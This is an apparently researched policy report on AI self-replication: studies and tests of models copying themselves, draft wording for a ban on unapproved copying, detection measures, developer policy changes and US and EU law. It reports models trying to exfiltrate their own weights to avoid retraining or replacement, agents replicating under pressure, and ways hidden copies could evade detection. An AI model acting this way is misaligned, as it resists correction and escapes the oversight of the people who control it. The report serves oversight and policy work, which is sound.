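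### A sceptical verdict

In their October 2026 review of loss of control, Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade. No other property in the review received it. They found two suitable studies, and judged that the 2025 paper by Pan and colleagues was evidence for the property and RepliBench was evidence against it. Under their rules, the evidence is unresolved when there is one moderately good study on each side.

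The two studies conflict less than this suggests, and both could easily be right about the models of early 2025. Pan and colleagues gave the agent a machine and found that it could often copy itself. Black and colleagues also tested whether agents could obtain resources and survive for long periods, and found that models could not yet do all of these things well enough.

Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so their verdict leaves out the Palisade experiments, the worm and Anthropic's tests on small devices, all of which came out in 2026. Under the review's rules, a couple more positive studies of similar quality would probably raise the grade to "weakly plausible". The 2026 experiments join the parts together, which neither of the earlier studies did.

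One of the review's criticisms still applies. Uuk and colleagues point out that nobody had shown sustained replication despite realistic obstacles, such as the need to acquire resources while avoiding detection. The 2026 experiments got much further, but the researchers removed some of those obstacles in all of them.

### The December 2026 network tests

The use of weak targets is the limitation that has become outdated fastest. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. The network has stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title took it over in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small,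 weakly defended network until April.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about one in five, but an attacker who can try again for $50 doesn't need to succeed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

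The models had some advantages. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results also cover only one way of obtaining hardware. They don't show that either model could get its own weights out of OpenAI or find enough chips to run them. A frontier model needs far more hardware than the small Qwen models, so even if its weights were stolen, there would be fewer places to run them.

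Company policies have given developers less reason to run a complete replication test on the newest closed models, though the results would be useful. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, a 2024 revision weakened this trigger and a 2026 revision removed it. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that doesn't hold up a release. Both companies made these changes while models' measured ability to replicate was rising.

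### Would a system try without an instruction?

In all the Palisade runs, the agent had an explicit instruction to copy itself. Evidence about what models do without such an instruction is much more limited, and most of it comes from situations that researchers designed to provoke self-copying.

In a 2024 experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When it had an opportunity, the model tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. Uuk and colleagues note that this behaviour depended heavily on what the model had been told about the threat to its values. The attempts might also have been a kind of role-play.

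Other studies found similar behaviour under pressure. Meinke and colleagues (2024) told frontier models that they were about to be replaced, and some tried to copy their weights to another server. When Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a group of machines and a task that was hard to complete with the resources available, more than half tried to replicate. An agent whose job is to keep a service running may start extra copies for the same reason a human engineer would, without any wish to escape. Those copies could still be unlisted and unknown to the keyholders.

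However, Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations by the end of 2025. They conclude that current systems may not have a lasting motivation to replicate, but expect pressure towards such a motivation as developers train agents to pursue goals over longer periods.

Refusals are some evidence that a model is disinclined to copy itself, but they are not very reliable. In the Palisade tests, the largest Qwen model refused in 62 percent of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78 percent against the later ones. A model with a settled objection to copying itself would presumably have refused more consistently.

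Better evidence may come slowly. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for agents and found that they mostly test for dangers imposed from outside, such as malicious instructions, and less often for dangers that arise within the agent.

### Outside the laboratory

In 2026, AI agents broke into real systems, which is part of what replication requires. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models compromised outside systems during tests that Anthropic had mistakenly connected to the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and they treated real machines as part of the exercise. Both companies reported break-ins, but neither reported a copy of a model running on the victims' hardware.

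The lack of a documented case is only moderately reassuring, because nobody monitors broadly for unauthorised copies. Large file transfers and newly installed models could reveal a copy, but both occur every day at companies that work with AI. A replicator that stayed small might look like an ordinary cloud customer, or only slightly slow down a television box it was running on.

If an AI system is found copying itself, it is more likely to be a small open-weight model that someone deliberately set loose than a frontier model that escaped. The small model's weights are already public, the hardware to run it is cheap, and the person provides the motive.

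## How can a ban on unapproved copying be worded and checked?

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a list of red lines for AI at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among the signatories. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system "able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities".

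A broader campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, began at the United Nations in September 2025. Its text, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* (2025), urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, don't endorse any particular red line, but one of their examples is a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Unlike the Beijing text, this wording doesn't require human assistance, and it covers only significant improvement.

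Both texts concern a system's ability to copy itself, whereas the World Economic Forum's version concerns the act: AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". Several open-weight models can already copy themselves, so a ban on the ability comes too late for them, but developers could still comply with a ban on the act.

The Beijing wording becomes more workable if "AI system" includes the safeguards around the model. A model that could copy itself on an open network may be unable to do so on an isolated machine, so a developer could comply by containing it. IDAIS would require developers to show through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems won't cross a red line. It is much more realistic to prove that the safeguards prevent copying than to prove that the model is incapable of it.

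### Five cases

Many cloud services start more instances of a model when customers send more requests. An ordinary program counts the requests and starts the copies, so the model hasn't copied "itself" and the ban doesn't apply. If the developer gives the job to an agent running on the same model, the ban covers only the copies that weren't approved. An engineer who limits the agent to 500 instances on the company's own machines has approved those instances in advance.

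Agents that start sub-agents are harder to classify. Suppose an agent divides a job among ten sub-agents, all instances of the same model on the developer's servers. Under a literal reading of the ban, it has copied itself ten times and needed "explicit" approval to do so. A user who asked for a market report probably never thought about sub-agents, but the developer did when it built the feature and set a limit. Treating the developer's decision as approval is sensible if the sub-agents stay on known hardware, stop when the job ends and are subject to the same stop order as the original agent.

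The rule should also treat a sub-agent's actions as those of the agent that started it. In the Palisade tests of open-weight models, Air and colleagues had one agent break into a machine and then start a sub-agent to install the copy. A rule that covered only the first agent's actions would not have applied to the copying.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to move a model to a new server. The agent transfers the weights, starts the model, checks that it answers and deletes the old file. The Global Call's wording allows this because the engineer explicitly authorised it. The Beijing wording also requires human assistance, and the agent did all the work, so a strict reader would call the move a breach. Requiring assistance has some value, because people are less likely to approve a copy absent-mindedly if they have to help make it, but it would also ban a lot of routine work. Both texts would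 forbid the move if nobody had asked for it. A move still counts as copying, because two copies exist until the agent deletes one.

The Claude and GPT models in the Palisade tests installed a Qwen model rather than their own weights. If the installed model is clearly weaker than the agent, the Beijing text does not cover it, because it is neither an exact copy nor a system "of similar or greater abilities". An agent could therefore install weaker models on many other people's machines without breaking this rule.

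The wording is much harder to apply to a model that writes the training code for its successor. The relevant phrases are "improve itself" and "new AI systems". A person still approves the training run, so the developer can argue that the successor had human approval and assistance. But the developer could make the same argument if the model wrote all the code, chose the data and designed the tests, and an engineer only started the run. The word "significantly" in the Global Call doesn't specify how much improvement is too much. "Similar or greater abilities" is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training.

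Copying and improvement need separate rules because copying happens at a particular time and place, so a computer can log it, while improvement is a matter of degree. A ban on copying would be easier to enforce if it didn't also cover self-improvement, which lawmakers have proposed banning in separate bills.

The wording works least well when a person releases open weights. A ban on the act of self-copying doesn't cover the release, because a person approved and carried it out and no AI system copied itself. Afterwards anyone can run the model, and neither text specifies whose approval counts. A criminal who tells the model to spread has given explicit human approval, and can easily provide some assistance too. If the ban instead covers the ability to self-copy, a developer that publishes a model with that ability has broken the rule, even if every user is harmless.

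### What approval has to contain

The approver needs authority over both the weights and the machine that will receive them. So a customer can't approve a copy of a developer's private model, and the developer can't approve a copy on a stranger's computer. A k-of-n approval rule would also make sense when weights leave a registered data centre, since otherwise one bribed or deceived employee could authorise an escape.

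The approval should identify the weights by their hash and state the number of copies, the machines and the tools each copy may use. Copies shouldn't inherit the approval. In Palisade's chain of three copies, each new copy received the original instruction. If that instruction had counted as an approval that copies could inherit, one person would have authorised an unlimited number of copies.

Approval also needs an end date so that it doesn't become permanent and forgotten. If a company starts extra copies for a busy weekend, approval for them could expire on Monday, and the software would shut them down unless somebody renewed it.

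Finally, the approver should know why the copy is needed, what the model can do, what recent audits found and how to stop the copy. This is especially important when an agent makes the request. If an agent describes a copy on an outside server as a routine backup and an engineer agrees, that approval does not cover an escape. IDAIS has a separate red line against systems that can consistently mislead designers or regulators about such dangers, but a single serious deception should be enough to invalidate an approval.

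People can't review every copying request closely. An employee who handled 200 requests in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each. Routine copies could have standing approval, limited to a set number of copies and a list of known machines, to give people time to consider unusual requests.

With these conditions, a workable rule might be:

> Nobody may operate an AI system that sets up a working copy of itself or another model unless a named person with authority over the weights and the machine has approved the copying in advance. The approval must be based on accurate information and last for a limited time. A standing approval must also name the machines and limit the number of copies.

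The World Economic Forum suggests that a good red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross and the same everywhere. A ban on unapproved copying is clear, but crossing it is less obviously unacceptable, since many breaches would be minor, such as copying under an expired approval. A regulator could treat those as paperwork offences and keep the red line for copies that nobody with authority ever approved.

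### Five ways to check

The most direct way to prevent unapproved copying is to guard the file containing the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) still lists its non-binding security plans from October 2024 on its policy page. They include requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights, making permissions temporary and giving researchers tools that don't access the weights directly. Anthropic also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders.

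Checks are most likely to miss copying by people with legitimate access. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in May 2025 that its security standard at the time didn't need to protect against sophisticated insiders. One reason was that the few employees who might be able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk from biological and other weapons. That may be right if the weapons risk comes mainly from many people being able to use the model, but one stolen file is enough to start an unlisted population of copies.

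Limits on outgoing data work because model files are so large. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and a service sends customers a million answers a day of about 8 kilobytes each, or 8 gigabytes in total. If a tenth of this traffic secretly carried weights, the file would take more than three years to get out. A developer can therefore set an alarm far below the size of the file without disturbing ordinary customers, although compression would make the file smaller.

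OpenAI has set stricter limits during research, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes containing models in isolated environments. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model online. OpenAI can stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order.

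Isolation fails if the software has an unknown flaw, as it did at OpenAI in July. It also can't contain weights that are already public. In some of the Palisade tests, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of transferring it from the first machine, although Air and colleagues hadn't suggested this.

An operator could keep a register of instances, recording where each one runs, which weights it uses, who approved it and when the approval ends. IDAIS wants governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Governments would then know who had a powerful model, but not how many copies were running. An auditor could compare a register of instances with records of chip use. If the register lists 10,000 instances with eight chips each, 80,000 chips should be busy. If the records show 80,400, the operator would have to explain the extra 400, which are enough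 to run 50 more instances.

If the measurements are off by 1 percent, the comparison could miss 800 chips that aren't in the register. It also can't detect a copy on someone else's hardware.

**Agent identifiers.** Each agent could carry a signed credential linking it to an instance and a responsible operator. A bank or website could check the credential before dealing with the agent, and would know whom to contact if something went wrong. But an unapproved copy might have no credential, use a stolen one or pretend to be a person. Identifiers would restrict such copies only where services turned away unidentified visitors, and turning them away would make it harder for people to use those services anonymously.

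**Customer checks by cloud providers.** Cloud providers that verify their customers' identities can make it harder for an AI system to rent chips under a false name. They could also watch for customers who suddenly start running many models. However, a small model needs only one data-centre chip, so checks that apply only to large customers would miss it. A copy could also run on a machine stolen from a verified customer, or find a person to rent one for it. Providers often can't see what customers are running, for good privacy reasons, and they have no role when a copy runs on a device outside the cloud, such as a television box.

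### How quickly somebody has to find a copy

These checks can reduce how often copies appear and how long they last. A simple model illustrates why both matter, though its numbers are invented. Suppose each unapproved copy makes c new copies a day and survives for T days before somebody removes it. On average, it leaves behind

R = cT

new copies. If R is below 1, the population eventually dies out, and if R is above 1, it tends to grow.

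With c = 0.2, each copy makes another every five days. If it survives for four days, R is 0.8, so 100 copies leave 80, which then leave 64. If it survives for ten days, R is 2, and the population doubles with each generation. Defenders have to remove copies within five days on average. If each copy could make one new copy a day, defenders would have to remove copies within one day on average.

A few long-lived copies can raise the average enough to sustain the whole population. Suppose defenders remove 90 percent of copies after two days, but the other 10 percent survive on neglected machines for 60 days. The average survival time is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.8 days, which makes R 1.56. Removing the short-lived copies after one day instead of two would lower R only to 1.38, but removing the long-lived ones after 20 days instead of 60 would lower it to 0.76, and the population would die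 out.

This is a reason to be careful with the ten-day median that Air and colleagues cite for detecting intruders. A median doesn't measure how long the slowest cases last, and whether copies spread may depend on those cases. Finding copies on machines that nobody maintains might do more good than better monitoring at well-defended companies.

The model assumes an endless supply of suitable machines, which the 2026 worm didn't have, so it overestimates the spread of large outbreaks. A small population of copies can also die out by chance. If each copy makes new ones independently at a constant rate, a population that starts from one copy has about a 20 percent chance of dying out even when R is 2.

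An incomplete clean-up may only delay the problem. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* describes a recommendation that crossing certain red lines should lead to a system's immediate termination, "including all copies". If defenders removed 95 percent of 800 copies but left R at 2, the remaining 40 would grow to more than 800 again within five generations. Defenders would also have to fix whatever let the copies spread.

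### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Developers could make the ban more useful by testing models before release for the ability to replicate themselves, and holding back those that have it unless adequate safeguards are in place. Anthropic and OpenAI once had similar policies but have since given replication a smaller role.

| Date | Policy | Role of replication |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | A trigger for stricter safeguards |
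| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | A "checkpoint" that leads to more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | No longer a capability threshold |
| Before April 2025 | OpenAI, first framework | Part of "model autonomy", one of the categories that could hold up a release |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | A research category |

The original triggers could keep a company from developing or deploying a model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI's first framework allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower.

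Anthropic explained in 2024 that it had chosen replication as a threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that replication, at the levels it first considered, didn't require the stricter safeguards. Anthropic gave a broader reason for the 2026 rewrite, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

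A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the 2024 checkpoint committed Anthropic to examining the problem but not to any particular action. They also asked why Anthropic needed more flexibility after a year of presumably learning more about the risk. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the move from "containment" to "security". Security is meant to stop people from stealing the weights, while containment is also meant to stop the model from taking them. The post concedes that the old policy didn't really require containment at the level in question.

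Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which partly overlaps with a ban on unapproved copying. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, such as models used inside an AI company. It is less clearly suited to a small model copying itself across neglected machines. When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, the newest version listed was still 3.4, from July.

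OpenAI gave a different reason. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it closely tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that its account of how replication could cause severe harm wasn't yet mature enough for close tracking. It promised more research and said it might track replication later.

OpenAI's definition is also hard to meet. A model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must do so without using abilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories. A model that spreads by breaking into computers would therefore come mainly under the cybersecurity category, which can still hold up a release, but one that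 quietly rented its own hardware might not come under any tracked category.

Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The revision would be a good opportunity to reconsider replication, since the 2026 tests have made it easier to measure.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies have moved away from a red line on replication, although the Global Call's organisers cite them as evidence that developers have begun to put red lines into practice. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the call, but their signatures don't bind their employers.

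Anthropic reasonably argues that a model copying itself onto a poorly secured system isn't a catastrophe by itself. This is a better argument for raising the threshold than for removing it. A developer could require stricter safeguards once a model can take its own weights out of a protected system, or keep copies running while defenders look for them.

### Containment rules for recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause on some experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

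The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed, specially built facilities. Biological containment meant using organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. For some experiments, the guidelines required that no more than one cell in 100 million be able to maintain the new DNA outside laboratory conditions. Researchers developed a weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that needed nutrients it was unlikely to find in the human gut.

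Isolated training is a form of physical containment. The closest equivalent to biological containment would be to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could run them, which would make a stolen file useless without the key. The NIH's numerical limit gave laboratories something to measure, which neither the Beijing text nor the Global Call provides. An AI rule could set a maximum success rate for escape under specified conditions, but an AI system, unlike bacteria, might look for flaws in the test or persuade a technician to let it out.

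The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s as evidence accumulated that many experiments were less dangerous than scientists had feared. Anthropic and OpenAI had much less evidence of safety when they relaxed their policies.

### Open weights

The 1976 guidelines also prohibited the deliberate release of organisms with recombinant DNA into the environment. Regulators later allowed releases case by case, and in 1987 researchers in California sprayed crops with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. Publishing a model's weights is similar to a deliberate release because the developer gives up control over where copies go.

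A case-by-case rule for open weights would require a replication test before publication. Testers would have to remove the model's tendency to refuse, since users can do the same after downloading it. OpenAI's framework already recommends further training when testing models whose weights the company plans to release. OpenAI also treats any single test as a lower limit on what a model can do, because people keep finding better tools and methods. A model could therefore pass the test and become able to replicate itself a year later, when nobody can withdraw the published weights.

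Choosing the pass mark would be difficult. If a single successful copy onto an easy target counted as failure, Qwen3.6-27B would fail, and many later models of similar size probably would too. Researchers and small companies use such models because they are cheap and can run on the user's own hardware. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, signed the Global Call, yet its GLM-5.2 completed a simplified replication test in 2026. If the call's example became law as written, Z.ai might have to stop developing GLM-5.2.

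Under a better pass mark, a model would fail only if it could copy itself to realistic targets, get past ordinary defences and survive for several weeks. This would allow more useful models but leave less time to act, since a model that failed would already be close to spreading in the real world. The developer would also need to keep the weights private until the test was over, which a rule could require and an auditor could check.

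For models that are already public, a ban on copying adds little to existing laws against breaking into computers. It would add most where an AI system rents hardware openly and pays its bills, because no hacking is involved and the cloud provider may notice nothing unusual. The provider would need a legal duty to identify the person responsible for the account, and to close the account if no one is.

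## What do laws and agreements require, and who can punish a breach?

Audit is the only one of the three controls with substantial rules. By December 2026 Illinois had passed a law requiring a yearly outside audit of large AI developers, the EU had a code of practice that calls for outside testing, and six companies had promised the White House they would hire auditors. None of these measures sets up a group of keyholders who can overrule an AI system, and none bans a system from copying itself without approval.

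### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document signed by President Trump and six companies on 29 September, deals mainly with audit. It calls for four layers of checks (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. This would rule out a model copying itself onto machines it had hacked, but wouldn't stop it from copying itself onto machines it had rented.

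The Accord originally set no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on the board committee is weaker, as each company "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

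As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, even if it never received a report.

The auditor doesn't have to meet any standard either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or agree a scope so narrow that the biggest risks fall outside it. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who may audit. The gap is real regardless, but rules copied from accounting could favour established firms like Schellman over groups like METR, which have much more experience of testing frontier models. Desai accepts that audits need both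 kinds of expertise.

The Accord sets no penalty for a breach. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force in charge of the Accord has used tougher language, warning companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force is building a system for reporting such incidents, and has until about mid-February to decide how the government should handle AI. It didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

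The government can hurt a company that breaks its commitments, although Congress didn't write the powers it would use for this purpose. An executive order in June set up a voluntary review of new models before release but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department's order on foreign users led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models worldwide. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this use of export controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model. It argues that OpenAI had taken note of the threat when it "voluntarily" agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

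If that is right, companies may keep to the Accord because they fear what else the government could do to them. That fear could work quite well for promises that officials care about, but it does little for the public, who can't see which promises those are.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Accord and the Paris Call, but Google and Meta signed only the Accord, and Microsoft only the Paris Call.

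### The EU's AI Act

The EU has the strongest penalties. Its AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is in this group. These providers must test their models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The American state laws use a training threshold ten times higher.

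The Act doesn't require an outside audit. The closest thing to one is in the July 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have to assess each model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception was sensible in 2025, when there were very few evaluators, but it becomes harder to justify as more firms enter the business.

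The AI Office gets the full results and the public gets a summary at most, so this is closer to outside testing for the regulator than to a public audit.

Signing the code is optional. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also tell a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

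The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act, came into force in July 2026. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the stop button in Article 14, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

The Act is less clear about models that a company never sells. Its duties start mainly when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

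### State laws in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's Attorney General can sue a company that doesn't. This design is clever because it lets the state enforce a company's own policy without legislators having to know what a good policy would contain.

California can enforce only what a company chose to write in its framework. If Anthropic's framework still treated self-replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, the state could fine the company for ignoring it, but Anthropic removed that trigger in February 2026. A company that changes its framework only has to publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days.

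New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 have a similar structure. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with California's law, and the table lists the main differences.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Outside audit | Time allowed to report a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August | Testing, under the code of practice | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
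| California SB 53 | In force | Not required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not required | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July | Every year | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |

Of the three states, only Illinois makes large developers pay for an annual independent audit of their safety practices, as Edinger (2026) explains in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law doesn't license the auditors or appoint anyone to oversee them, so Desai's complaint about the Accord applies to some extent here.

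The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue. Suppose that skipping a proper audit would let this developer release a model a week earlier and earn an extra $100 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to get caught, whereas a $1.5 billion fine would deter it even if the chance of getting caught were only 7 percent.

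This somewhat understates the state penalties, because prosecutors could count several violations at once. A lawsuit also produces documents and bad publicity, which may worry a company more than the fine.

A bigger weakness is the definition of an incident. In California, the theft of weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if somebody dies or gets hurt. A model that copied itself to a rented server and did nothing else wouldn't count, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It isn't obvious that the law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody was hurt. The EU's code is better on this point because it gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including cases where a model takes its own weights.

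California pays more attention than the EU to what happens inside a company. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Bills before Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte, has the most detailed audit rules of any federal proposal. It was developed alongside an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with Democrat Lori Trahan. The July text would require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other.

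The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would face a second kind of review. An auditor licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether their safety measures were good enough, as well as whether they followed their own rules. The department would have to revoke the auditor's licence if a model the auditor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor showed that it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored.

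That rule gives auditors a strong reason not to be lenient, but also a reason to list every weakness they can think of in case one matters later, and a report with 200 warnings is not much more useful than one with none.

Under the bill's strange standard, a developer's safety measures are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would therefore have to estimate a model's benefits, which requires very different skills from testing it, and a company could justify a higher risk of catastrophe by promising a more useful product.

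The bill corrects California's definition by making any theft of weights or loss of control a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. It defines 22 terms, but "loss of control" isn't one of them. Published definitions of the phrase differ on whether recovery has to be nearly impossible, so a company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a report was due.

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act goes much further, and is the only one of these proposals that touches on all three controls. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, summarises the plan that Khanna gave to CNBC in late September:

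- **Audit:** Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report straight to a new federal agency, which would also license the training and release of models.
- **Override:** The agency would set standards for kill switches. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment would face criminal penalties.
- **Replication:** The bill would add controls to stop models from escaping laboratories. It would also ban models that improve themselves, or that change their own containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and the agency approves.

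Having auditors report to the agency would stop the company from redacting what the government sees, a problem that none of the embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic has solved. The criminal penalties need more care. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute both switched off some safeguards to measure what their models could do. A law that made this a crime without an exception for authorised tests would stop some of the most useful testing as well as reckless testing. It would also be more likely to punish the engineer who switched off the safeguards than the executive who wanted the test finished quickly.

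Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). There are similar efforts in Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). A ban on superintelligence would make the three controls less necessary in the long run, but it wouldn't replace them now, because the open-weight models that copied themselves in tests in 2026 are far from superintelligent.

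The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute published on 4 December, would require independent safety tests before a company uses or deploys a dangerous system, and would ban the most dangerous systems. Because the testing requirement applies to use as well as deployment, it would cover internal models as well as products. The institute notes that no federal law requires a model's risks to be evaluated before release.

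Congress could also weaken existing rules. The Great American AI Act draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but in return would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

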